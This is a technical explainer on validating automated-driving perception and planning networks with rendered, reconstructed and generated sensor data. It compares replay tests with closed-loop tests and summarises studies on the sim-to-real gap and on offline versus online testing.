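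Such a check requires details that many benchmarks omit. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a 2026 review of sensor systems for automated vehicles, recommends that researchers report the severity, distance, object class and sensor configuration for every weather or corruption result. They should also state whether they adapted the calibration or retrained the network for the test. The review also recommends describing recordings by measured visibility, precipitation and dirt on the sensors instead of labels such as "rain" or "night".

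## Rendered and reconstructed sensor data

A corruption changes how a recorded scene reaches the sensors, but not the scene itself. Simulated fog, for example, can't move the pedestrian at dusk closer to the car or replace her with a child. If nobody recorded such a scene, software has to compute what the sensors would have output. Engineers call the result **synthetic sensor data**.

Simulation software can draw a scene from 3D models, rebuild it from a recorded drive, or generate it with a neural network trained on images. None of these methods copies a real street perfectly, so a driving network may behave differently on the synthetic data than on real data of the same situation. This difference is called the **sim-to-real gap**, and a team needs to know how large it is before relying on the test results.

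### Drawing a scene with a graphics engine

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs on the game engine Unreal. To compute one moment of the dusk scene, a simulator of this kind:

1. puts every object and light source in its place,
2. finds the surface visible at each camera pixel and calculates its colour from the material and the light,
3. imitates the camera by adding effects such as lens distortion, blur and noise,
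4. sends a virtual ray along each lidar beam and measures the distance to the first surface it hits.

A radar model also has to calculate the Doppler shift and, to produce ghosts, follow rays that bounce off walls or guardrails. *SimFusion* (2026) contrasts such high-fidelity simulators with simpler ones that typically don't simulate sensors and instead supply the true object positions. In its experiments, the simpler tests ran 1.8 to 4 times faster, but they can't evaluate a detector because they contain no images.

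In a rendered scene, engineers can set a pedestrian's distance, her coat and the height of the sun exactly, and change one while keeping the others fixed. The ground truth is also exact because the rendering program placed every object, including distant people whom annotators of a real recording might miss.

A simulated scene contains only what somebody has modelled. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares roadside lidar data with data from simulated copies of the sites. The copies had no walking pedestrians. A simulated frame held about 220,000 points, while the real test frames were cropped to 50,000. The simulated objects were smaller and had fewer points, and the boxes around them were tighter than the ones annotators drew. A difference in box size can lower a detector's score even if the detector finds every object.

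Lidar intensity is hard to simulate too. An echo's intensity depends on how well the material reflects infrared light, but 3D models made for games usually store only visible colours. A coat that looks black to a camera may reflect infrared light well. If the simulator calculates intensity from distance alone, white road paint looks no brighter than the asphalt. A network that finds lane markings by their intensity would then fail in the simulator even though it works on the road.

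Copying a real street into a simulator introduces position errors. In the master's thesis *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering* (2025–26 academic year), Jannussi rebuilt a recorded route in CARLA. Software found 197 of the 217 parked cars using lidar, with an average position error of 0.39 m, and 155 using only the camera, with an average error of 1.72 m. The framework lets a person correct such errors by hand. The road in the rebuilt scene overlapped with the road in the real images by about 90%, but the overlap for cars was only 56%. CARLA maps built from road data alone also lack buildings and trees.

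### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Software can also learn the appearance of a street from the recording itself. A **neural radiance field**, or NeRF, stores the scene in a neural network:

1. The software works out where the camera was and which way it pointed for each recorded image.
2. For any point in the scene and any viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. The density is high in solid objects and close to zero in air.
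3. To compute a pixel, the software samples points along the line of sight and blends their colours.
4. It compares the result with the recorded pixel and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.
5. After many rounds, it can render images from positions where the camera never was.

**3D Gaussian splatting** stores the scene as a large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians:

1. The software starts with a rough cloud of 3D points and puts a Gaussian at each one.
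2. It gives each Gaussian a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction.
3. It projects the Gaussians onto the image and blends them from front to back.
4. It compares the image with the recorded one and adjusts the Gaussians.
5. To render a new view, it projects the finished Gaussians from another camera position.

Splatting renders much faster because it doesn't have to run a network at many points for every pixel. It still uses a large number of Gaussians. *Instant NuRec* (2026), a fast reconstruction method, uses about 2.2 million for 18 frames.

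Both methods blend colours in the same way. If $c_i$ is the colour and $\alpha_i$ the opacity of the $i$-th sample or Gaussian, counted from the camera, the pixel's colour is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Each surface adds its brightness times its opacity to the pixel, scaled by the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. If the reconstruction gives a pedestrian's coat a brightness of 40 and an opacity of 0.9, and the hedge behind it is opaque with a brightness of 60, the pixel's brightness is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42.

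An opaque coat with a brightness of 42 would give the same pixel, so we can't tell from this image which version is right. Images from other positions would help, but a recording contains only images taken along the car's path. If the new viewpoint is 2 m to the side, a bright shop window may be behind the coat, and the slightly transparent version would let some of the window's light through. Reconstructions usually get worse away from the recorded path because of errors like this.

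Engineers can choose the viewpoint and edit objects in a scene reconstructed from a recording. *Real2Sim* (2026), for example, models moving objects separately from the background, so a user can change a single car. The ground truth comes from the recording's labels, converted to the new viewpoint, so it keeps any errors in those labels. The light and weather stay as they were during the recording, and the software has to estimate the far side of a van that the recording vehicle never passed.

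*SimULi* (2025) uses separate Gaussians for cameras and lidar because standard Gaussian splatting assumes an ideal pinhole camera and doesn't suit lidar's uneven scan pattern. *LiDAR-GS++* (2025) reports that earlier lidar reconstructions also got worse when the viewpoint moved sideways.

### Generating a scene

During training, software adds noise to images until only noise is left, and a diffusion model learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. A text prompt steers the content, and an extra network such as ControlNet makes the image follow a layout, such as a map of which pixels should show road, cars or people. Video models produce a series of images, and **world models** can also predict how a scene continues if the car brakes or steers.

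Engineers can set the prompt, the layout and the random seed, but they don't directly control the resulting picture. The layout is reliable ground truth only if the picture matches it. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, warn that software that makes simulated images look more realistic can remove a pedestrian or shift a lane boundary. If the label still lists the removed pedestrian, the scoring program will count a miss against the driving network.

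Objects can also change between frames. In the images that Jannussi generated with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, vehicles changed colour or shape over time, which could make tracking software treat one car as two. An automatic measure of the similarity between consecutive frames did not detect this problem. On its scale, 1 means identical, so a frozen camera would get a perfect score. Stable Diffusion scored 0.95 and splatting 0.77, although the splatted scene looked steadier. Most pixels in the generated frames hardly changed, while the splatted frames had small variations almost everywhere.

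Newer video models may do better. According to the survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), systems that use diffusion models and splatting preserve geometry and consistency over time. Some methods combine the approaches. *NeuralSRender* (2026) takes the geometry from CARLA and uses a video model to create a realistic appearance.

| Method | What engineers can set exactly | Ground truth | Typical errors |
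|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine | Objects, light and sensors | Exact | Missing objects, simple materials, wrong lidar intensity |
| Reconstruction | Viewpoint and edited objects | Labels from the recording | Artefacts away from the recorded path |
| Generative model | Prompt, layout and random seed | The layout, if the picture follows it | Missing objects, changes between frames |

### Generate once and keep the result

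If a team generates a new dusk clip for every test, versions 7 and 8 of its network receive different input. The team should generate the clip once, store it under a version number and replay it like a real recording. In *Testing for the Future*, a post by the simulator company Parallel Domain, McNamara (2025) also recommends rerunning identical scenarios to find regressions.

The team should store the images themselves, because the same random seed and settings can produce different images on another processor or after a simulator update. Without compression, 20 seconds of images from six cameras take up about 6.2 GB. The team should also store the settings so that it can trace an error in the clip to its source.

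Freezing the clip also makes it practical to inspect. People can look through the images once, check that the pedestrian is really there and discard frames with obvious defects, which they couldn't do if every test produced new images.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used a fixed seed to select 96 pairs of real and synthetic images and listed the pairs in a file. They then generated the images with fixed settings and calculated all their scores from a single stored set.

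Rendered scenes have an advantage over recordings when the car gets a new camera, because the team can render the old scenes again with the new camera's properties. This produces a new test clip, so the old software has to run on it too. Replaying a fixed clip is still an open-loop test, even when the clip is rendered.

### Equal scores, different pedestrians

A team can measure the sim-to-real gap by driving through a real scene, reconstructing it, and running the same network on the real and synthetic data. Using the same scene for both avoids the problem in *S2R-Bench*, where the real and artificial snow data came from different drives.

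Comparing average scores is not enough. In this invented example, the network finds eight of ten pedestrians in both versions of a street:

| Pedestrian | Real recording | Rendered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a dark coat in front of a hedge | Missed | Found |
| Child between parked cars | Missed | Found |
| Man with an umbrella | Found | Missed |
| Woman pushing a bicycle | Found | Missed |
| Six others | Found | Found |
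| **Share found** | **80%** | **80%** |

The network finds eight of the ten pedestrians in both the real recording and the rendered copy, but its result is the same in both for only six of them. Two unrelated detectors that each found 80% would agree on 68% on average, so here the rendered copy doesn't help predict whom the network will miss on the road. Perhaps the renderer smoothed the hedge, which made the dark coat stand out, and smeared the umbrella. A team that used only the rendered copy would work on detecting pedestrians with umbrellas and leave the problem with dark coats unsolved.

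*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the same point about simulators in general, that similar average results can hide very different failures. It also distinguishes chance from bias, since more test data make both averages more precise but don't remove a systematic difference between real and synthetic scenes.

A team also can't judge the gap between rendered and real images by eye. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) explains that similar images guarantee similar outputs only if small changes to an image can't change the network's output much. Driving networks don't generally have this property, so even a nearly perfect rendering can produce a different output from the real image.

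### Detectors on rendered streets

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues report what they describe as the first large study of the gap between real and neurally rendered images. They used a NeRF-based method to re-create images from 111 nuScenes scenes and ran three camera-based detectors on the real and rendered images.

**Detection agreement** is the average of two scores, one that treats the detections on the real images as ground truth for those on the rendered images, and one that does the reverse. It shows whether a network makes the same mistakes on both. A score of 100 means full agreement.

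| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, rendered | Share lost | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |

PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally on real images, but BEVFormer did far better than PETR on rendered ones. The gap between real and rendered results is therefore specific to each combination of renderer and network, so a team can't rely on a gap measured in someone else's study. It may also have to measure the gap again after a major change to its own network.

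Those renderings were close to the recorded path. When Lindström and colleagues moved the viewpoint sideways, they had no real images from the new viewpoints, so they compared BEVFormer's detections with those from the original images. Agreement fell from 77 to 68 at 1 m and 60 at 2 m, even though they had retrained BEVFormer to tolerate rendering errors. Part of the drop may have occurred because some objects were hidden behind others in the new view.

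Another experiment suggests that the renderer isn't always the cause of poor performance. When the cameras were turned by 90°, a network that maps lanes and road edges scored only 5.2. After training with rotated views, it scored 17.3 on the same kind of images. Much of the original drop in score came from the network's unfamiliarity with such a view, a distribution shift that could also occur on a real road.

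Retraining with rendered images also narrowed the gap on the recorded path. FCOS3D's score on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, and its score on real images fell by one point. But retraining changes the network under test, so the result applies only if the car uses the retrained network.

The study left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the conditions in which cameras perform worst.

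Real images are lacking away from the path, so renderings there are hard to check. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) therefore reconstructs each scene using only the front camera, then renders the view from the front-left camera. This rendering can be compared with the real image that the front-left camera recorded.

### Why training results don't answer the question

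Many papers on synthetic data instead measure how well a network trained on synthetic images performs on real ones. In *NeuralSRender*, a detector trained on improved CARLA images reached a precision of 40.6 on real photographs, compared with 35.1 for one trained on the original images. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) replaced 10% of a detector's real training data with generated images, and the score barely changed, from 37.59 to 37.67. But removing the 10% without replacing it might have made little difference too.

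These results show that the images are useful for training, but not whether a trained network performs the same on them as on real ones. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compared two traffic-cone detectors in an experiment with laboratory robots. The detector trained on real images performed almost equally on real and simulated images, while the one trained on simulated images performed very differently on the two. The simulator was therefore good enough for testing the first detector but poor for training the second, though cones in a laboratory are much simpler than a street.

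Agreement between simulators doesn't show that they match reality. *Instant NuRec* ranked five driving systems in the same order as a slower reconstruction method, but both methods could have the same errors.

### The best-looking images matched fewer cars

Jannussi's thesis compares three kinds of image with real recordings of the same route. The table gives the results for cloudy weather. FID measures how much a set of images differs from the real set, based on features from a standard image network, and lower is better. Vehicle precision is the share of vehicles detected in the synthetic images that match one in the real images.

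| Method | FID | Vehicle precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting | 31 | 28% |
| NeRF | 44 | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion | 99 | 38% |

Stable Diffusion produced the least realistic images but placed the most vehicles correctly. Jannussi attributes this to small errors in aligning the virtual camera with the real one, which made the two reconstruction methods render the street from slightly wrong positions and misplace the cars. Stable Diffusion followed a layout from the simulator, so its cars were closer to their correct positions.

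The low scores for splatting and NeRF therefore reflect the alignment as well as the rendering. A team should rule out alignment errors before blaming the renderer or the network. The ranking also depends on the test's purpose. When the driving network steered a simulated car using these images, its behaviour was closest to reality with splatting.

Jannussi used one route and one driving network, so the order of the three methods may differ for other routes or networks. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports an overlap of 58% for cars over 3,144 frames, but it describes a very similar framework, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

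### The right output for the wrong reason

A network can give the same output for a real and a synthetic image while relying on different parts of them. Suppose it steers 3° to the left for both images, but relies on the lane marking in the real one and on an artefact along the skyline in the synthetic one. If testers then erase the marking from both images to simulate worn paint, the steering changes only for the real image, so the synthetic test would pass a network that fails on the road.

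Safaei and colleagues developed a measure for this. Their software searches for a small change to an image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most form a map of the decisive evidence. The software averages the map over the $n$ cells of a coarse grid and compares the real map $m^{r}$ with the synthetic map $m^{s}$:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(m^{r}_p - m^{s}_p\right)^2$$

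A small $D$ means that the network relied on similar areas in both images.

Safaei and colleagues (2025) used 2,126 image pairs, each containing a KITTI photograph and the matching computer-generated image from Virtual KITTI 2. They tested one network that steers, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. On pairs set aside for testing, how similar a network's outputs were for the two images correlated only weakly with how similar its evidence was, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.13 for the three networks. A score based on outputs would therefore have given little indication of whether the evidence matched.

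The 2026 study tested the 96 stored pairs with the same three networks and ten image generators, for a total of 2,880 cases. In 426 cases (15%), the generated image ranked high for appearance and output, but the evidence differed strongly. These rankings are relative. With the basic generator, the road areas that the network marked in the real and generated images overlapped by only 38% on average, so the outputs often differed too.

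Some of the worst-looking images gave the best agreement. Safaei and colleagues classed one generator as a failure because its pictures were so poor, yet the overlap of the marked road areas rose to 58%. This may be partly because the two scores use different references. The appearance score compares the generated image with the Virtual KITTI version, while the output score compares the network's results on the generated image with its results on the real photograph.

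This seems to contradict Lindström and colleagues, who found that FID and another measure of visual similarity were good indicators of detection agreement. But Lindström's team compared appearance with a detector's output, whereas Safaei and colleagues were mainly interested in the evidence behind the output. The image sets and networks also differed. A visual score can be an easy way to find bad renderings if the team has checked that it works for its own network.

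Two methods of computing the evidence maps ranked the generators consistently only for the drivable-road network. The 2025 study reported that adjusting an image generator to match the evidence improved the match, but when Safaei and colleagues retrained whole generators for the 2026 study, they found no significant improvement for any of the three networks. For now, the maps are better for finding suspicious image pairs for an engineer to examine than for ranking simulators.

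## What replay cannot show about driving

In replay, the car follows a fixed path whatever the network outputs, whether the images are real, altered or rendered. This matters little for a detector, but if the network plans or steers, the test never shows the results of the network's errors.

### Half a metre in four seconds

Suppose a network drives along a straight road at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and holds a heading 0.5° too far to the left. In 4 seconds the car covers 60 m and drifts sideways by

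$$60\ \text{m} \times \tan 0.5^\circ \approx 0.52\ \text{m}$$

A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after about six seconds.

In a replay test, the same network receives a recording of the same road. At second 4 the image still shows the car in the middle of the lane, because the human driver kept it there. The network's output is again off by 0.5°, and the scoring program records the error, but the next image also shows the car in the middle of the lane. The average error for the whole clip is 0.5°, which passes any test with a tolerance of 1°.

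Another network might make the same error in the middle of the lane but steer back firmly once the car is 20 cm off centre. That network would be safe on this road. Both networks get the same score in replay because the recording contains no image taken 20 cm off centre.

A constant error in the steering angle is worse, because the car keeps turning. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase stay 0.5° too far to the left, the car is almost 6 m off course after 60 m. In practice, the lane would shift in the camera images and the network would probably correct the steering long before that, but the recording can't show how well.

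### How errors grow with time

Many driving networks learn by imitation, meaning that training teaches them to copy what a human driver did. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how badly such a network can do once it drives by itself. Suppose that in situations from the expert's own drives, the network chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$. A drive has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

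$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the network's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's.

Errors can grow with the square of the number of steps because one error can lead to more. Suppose a network errs with probability 0.001 at each step on the expert's path and never returns to the path after its first error. On average, it spends about 4.9 of 100 steps off the path, and about 18.8 of 200, nearly four times as many. In replay, the next step shows the expert's path even after an error, so the same network averages only 0.1 errors in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

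This is an upper limit, and Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach quadratic growth but many don't. The theorem also treats an action as either the same as the expert's or different. Steering angles almost never match exactly, so a team applying the theorem to steering has to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the network itself gets into and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the car is 20 cm off centre, $u$ is small because the expert can easily bring it back, but a car that has entered a junction on a red light may not be recoverable.

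In the training method DAgger, the network drives, an expert states the right action for each situation it reached, and the network trains again on the old and new examples together. The method supplies the off-centre images that an ordinary recording lacks, but it needs a simulator or a car in which the network can make mistakes.

### What an open-loop test can judge

Replay is a sound way to test perception frame by frame or over short clips. The pedestrian at dusk is at a known place in the image at second 9.5, so a tester can check whether the detector finds her, and the detector's output has no effect on that image. Tracking her for two or three seconds is also a fair test if the car would have been in roughly the same place with the new software.

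Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), a post by a company that sells such tools, makes a similar distinction. In its example, a test car approaches the end of a traffic jam and the safety driver brakes. Replay can show whether the software detected the stopped cars, but not whether the test car would have hit them if the driver hadn't braked.

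The company's tool runs perception on the recorded data, converts each detected object's position to a simulated car's point of view, and lets the planner drive that car among the objects. The tool doesn't need to render images, but the detections still come from the recorded position. If the simulated car brakes later than the real one did, it gets closer to the jam than the camera was, and nobody knows what the detector would have found from there.

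Other road users cause a similar problem because their recorded movements don't respond to the new planner. Suppose the recorded driver slowed down to let a van merge, but the new planner doesn't slow down. The recorded van still merges into the space the car would now occupy, so the scoring program counts a collision, though a real van driver might have waited.

A recording can also show the network what the human driver did. Many planners receive the car's own speed and recent path as inputs. In the dusk clip, the human driver brakes at second 10, so the recorded speed falls from then on. A network that has learned only that a slowing car usually keeps slowing will plan to brake even if it hasn't detected the pedestrian, a kind of mistake researchers call causal confusion. On the road, no human driver brakes first, so the network wouldn't have that cue. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025),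 in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that scores based on path error tend to favour trivial planners and ones that rely on the car's past motion.

### Passing offline and leaving the lane

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, examined how often offline and online tests disagree for three steering networks from a 2016 competition. They used a commercial simulator to generate 90 scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, each network received images from a drive that the simulator had steered, and failed if its steering was off by an average of 2.5° or more. In the online test, the network steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed about 1 m or more from the lane centre.

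| Network | Scenarios failed when driving | Failures also found offline | Failures missed offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 36 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 15 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 23 | 53 |

The offline test missed 150 of 224 failures, or two thirds. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. In only two cases did the car drive acceptably after failing the offline test, and both times the road was too short for it to drift further. Failing the offline test was therefore strong evidence of bad driving, but passing it gave very little assurance that the car would drive acceptably.

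These networks drove badly in general, so an offline pass looks less reliable here than it would for a better network. They were trained on recordings from sunny weather but tested in simulated snow and fog. The offline error limit of 2.5° may also have been too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it because they calculated that such an error moves a car 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a constant heading error, but the same error at the front wheels would move the car about 4 m. They report that halving the limit changed the counts but not the conclusion.

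They also looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough, such as straight roads or rain. No rule they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy, and the rules differed from one network to the next.

Two years later, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated the study in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that an average over the whole drive mixes a few bad seconds with a lot of good driving, and that the simulator's driver and the network had followed different paths, so the "correct" steering angles belonged to different images.

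Researchers trained two neural networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11 m track and to drive in a simulator of the same track. For each network in each setting, they compared 18 sections of normal driving with 18 drives in which altered images made the car leave the road. In the failed drives, they scored only the last three seconds before the car left the road. For the correct steering angle, they used the angle paired with the most similar image in the training data.

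Offline and online verdicts now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur in the simulator. On the physical car, agreement was 83% for Autumn and either 81% or 86% for Chauffeur (the paper's table and text differ). When Stocco and colleagues instead averaged over the whole drive, as the earlier study had done, the offline test missed at least 8 of the 18 simulated failures for each network, though the table and text again differ on the exact counts.

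Scoring should take into account the worst few seconds of a clip, not only its average. But the replication doesn't show that replaying ordinary recordings would reveal such failures. The three seconds that revealed this one came from the network's own failing drive, and a team can get such images only by letting the network drive. Most teams replay recordings of careful human drivers, which contain no such seconds.

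### Detecting an obstacle and driving into it

UniAD and VAD are planners that receive images from all round the car. In RoboDriveBench's open-loop test, the paths they planned on unaltered recordings almost never led to a collision. In the 2024 workshop paper *Neural Rendering for Safety-critical Autonomous Driving Simulation*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues let both planners drive in scenes reconstructed from nuScenes.

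The simulator repeats four steps. It renders the camera images for the car's current position, the planner outputs a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a vehicle model computes the next position. Each test scenario includes another vehicle, either stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side, which the car would hit after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. There were 20 such scenarios, each run 100 times with small random changes.

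UniAD normally uses a separate program to move its planned path away from expected obstacles. Ljungbergh's team tested both planners with and without such a correction. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that uses only the objects the planners detect. Under this rule, the car keeps a constant speed and brakes when an object is less than two seconds ahead in a corridor 4 m wide.

| Driver | Collisions, stationary vehicle | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Collisions, vehicle from the side |
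|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, path straight from the network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected path | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, path straight from the network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected path | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

In the first column, a two-line rule using UniAD's detected objects stopped for the stationary vehicle in nine cases out of ten, while following the planner's own path led to a collision in almost nine out of ten. The detector had worked, and an open-loop test of perception would have been right to pass it. In most of the crashes that Ljungbergh and colleagues inspected, the network had consistently detected the other vehicle but still didn't react to it.

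Collision rates alone make the braking rule look useless against oncoming vehicles. The study's score shows more, because it also rewards a slower impact:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the car does nothing. The rule with UniAD's detections scored 1.80 against oncoming vehicles, which corresponds to an impact at about 55% of $v_r$. UniAD's uncorrected path scored 0.10. The few runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that, so the car hardly slowed down in the other runs.

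Closing the loop only partly explains why UniAD's collision rate was 0.13% in RoboDriveBench and 88% here. These scenes were built to end in a collision, whereas ordinary nuScenes drives contain none. Rendering may also have contributed, since objects very close to the camera sometimes looked unrealistic. The scenes contained no pedestrians because the renderer could handle only rigid objects. Both planners date from 2023, so their collision rates are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

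### The same faults on a recording and on a street

The most direct evidence on sensor faults comes from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026). Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco applied 72 kinds of camera and lidar corruption to recorded data and then to the live sensor data of a moving Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h on a public street with no lane markings, where parked cars stuck out into the lane.

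One of the two systems tested is a neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. The other is a modular lidar system that groups nearby points into objects by geometry, so its perception isn't a driving network in the sense used here.

For the offline test, they used a recording of 128 seconds with 3,840 images and 640 lidar scans. They measured how far each corruption moved the steering command away from the network's own output on the clean image, and how many objects the lidar system still detected. On the street, they started with the strongest setting and reduced it only if the car failed. Some results for the camera network:

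| Corruption | Highest mean squared steering error offline | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 1.88 | Completed at the strongest setting |
| Evened-out brightness | 1.30 | Completed at the strongest setting, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.73 | Oversteered at the three strongest settings |
| Glass blur | 0.50 | Oversteered at the three strongest settings |
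| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at the strongest setting, near the end of the route |

A team that ranked these five by offline error would have focused on raindrops and overlooked the high-pass filter. Across all the corruptions, the camera system's offline error and failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the same order in both tests and 0 means no relation. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40. Both estimates are considerably uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.46 to 0.64 for the camera and 0.16 to 0.61 for the lidar.

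None of the five worst camera cases offline was among the five worst on the street, and for lidar, two of the five were. The correlations are better evidence than these overlaps. The team seems to have driven each combination of corruption and severity only once, so every failed combination has a failure rate of 100%, and picking the five "worst" from so many ties is somewhat arbitrary.

The lidar results suggest why an average detection rate can mislead. With uniform noise added to the points, the system kept 94% of its detections on average, but one run ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. Random thinning of the points left only 74% of the detections, but the car completed the route at the strongest setting. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles vanish and reappear between consecutive scans, which can stop the planner from settling on a path. A detection rate of 94%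 could mean that the system always misses one small object at the edge of the scene, or that it detects the nearest car in some scans and misses it in others.

Offline failures were less reliable warnings here than in the 2021 study, because raindrops changed the steering a lot but did no harm. One reason may be that the offline score measured any change in the output, including changes the car could correct a moment later.

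The study has gaps that matter for bad weather. Each altered image had to be ready within 33 milliseconds, but the fog effect for camera images took 288 milliseconds, so the team did not drive with it. The most detailed snow effect for lidar took about 35 seconds per scan, so the team used a simpler approximation. The tests used one car on one street, and the camera network had been trained on that street.

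Corrupted recordings were still useful for training. The team retrained the camera network on a mix of clean and corrupted images, then drove with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. So training on a set of corruptions can make a network much more robust, even if their offline scores don't show which is the most dangerous.

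### Views rendered before the test

Closed-loop tests with rendered images are slow because the simulator can't render the next image until the planner has acted. Pseudo-simulation, Cao and his team's method, instead renders views from points beside the recorded path in advance.

The planner first receives a real recorded scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. Software moves a simple model of the car along this path, with other vehicles reacting by fixed rules, and computes a score $s_1$. A serious failure, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the road, halves the score or reduces it to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, comfort and similar measures.

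The planner then receives images rendered from positions around the point that the human driver had reached after four seconds. These positions are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along the road. The planner plans another four seconds from each, and each plan gets its own score $s_2^i$. The views closest to where the planner's own first path ended count most:

$$s = s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lVert x_i - \hat{x}\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

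Here $x_i$ is the position of view $i$, $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first path, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1.

Suppose the car that drifts 0.52 m to the left in four seconds travels as far along the road as the human driver did. If the distances are in metres, the view from 0.5 m to the left gets 63% of the weight, the view from 1 m to the left gets 20%, and the view from the middle of the lane gets 16%. A planner that steers back from the 0.5 m view keeps a good score and one that continues towards the edge of the road loses most of its score, whereas ordinary replay would have scored them equally.

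Cao and colleagues compared the method with a closed-loop simulator, using 83 planners and eight-second drives. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores ($R^2 = 0.8$). The best open-loop score in the comparison accounted for 70%. The gain is modest because that open-loop score was already quite good, as it counted collisions and road departures instead of the distance from the human's path. The method needed an average of 13 planner runs per scene, compared with 80 in the simulator.

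Those 83 planners received the true positions of all objects and a detailed map instead of images, so the 80% applies to planning decisions and not to how a network reacts to sensor data. A smaller check used a camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images of the same scenes, and 44.2 on the views beside the path. Rendering errors therefore seem to explain little of the drop to 44.2. But the shifted views also show a later moment in the drive, which may itself have been harder.

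The method checks the planner's recovery only once, after four seconds, whereas a car on the road would replan many times in that period. It covers only positions within 2 m to either side of the human driver's path, and it discards starting points where the car would already be off the road or in a collision. It also ignores a rule violation if the human driver committed the same one. Its scores agree with those from another simulator, but Cao's team does not claim that they predict performance on real roads.

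The most important gap for sensor failures is that Cao and colleagues removed recordings with water droplets or lens flare before reconstructing the scenes. The rendered views therefore show only what clean cameras would have seen. Testers could add fog or mud to the stored views, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the scores would then still agree with closed-loop driving.

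## Choosing the test recordings and judging what a pass proves

Replay can test perception fairly, but a pass applies only to the kinds of situation in the test set. If version 8 of the network detects the pedestrian in all 300 clips but none of the clips contains fog, the team still doesn't know how it performs in fog. The team therefore has to choose the recordings carefully before it can say what a pass proves.

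### From the ODD to a list of tests

A team can start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which it designed the system, and a list of triggering conditions, which set off a weakness in the system. Earlier failures, accident reports and the physics of the sensors all suggest entries for that list. The team then sorts everything into factors and picks a few settings for each. For a car that has to detect people in town, the result might be:

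| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog with 150 m visibility, fog with 50 m visibility | 5 |
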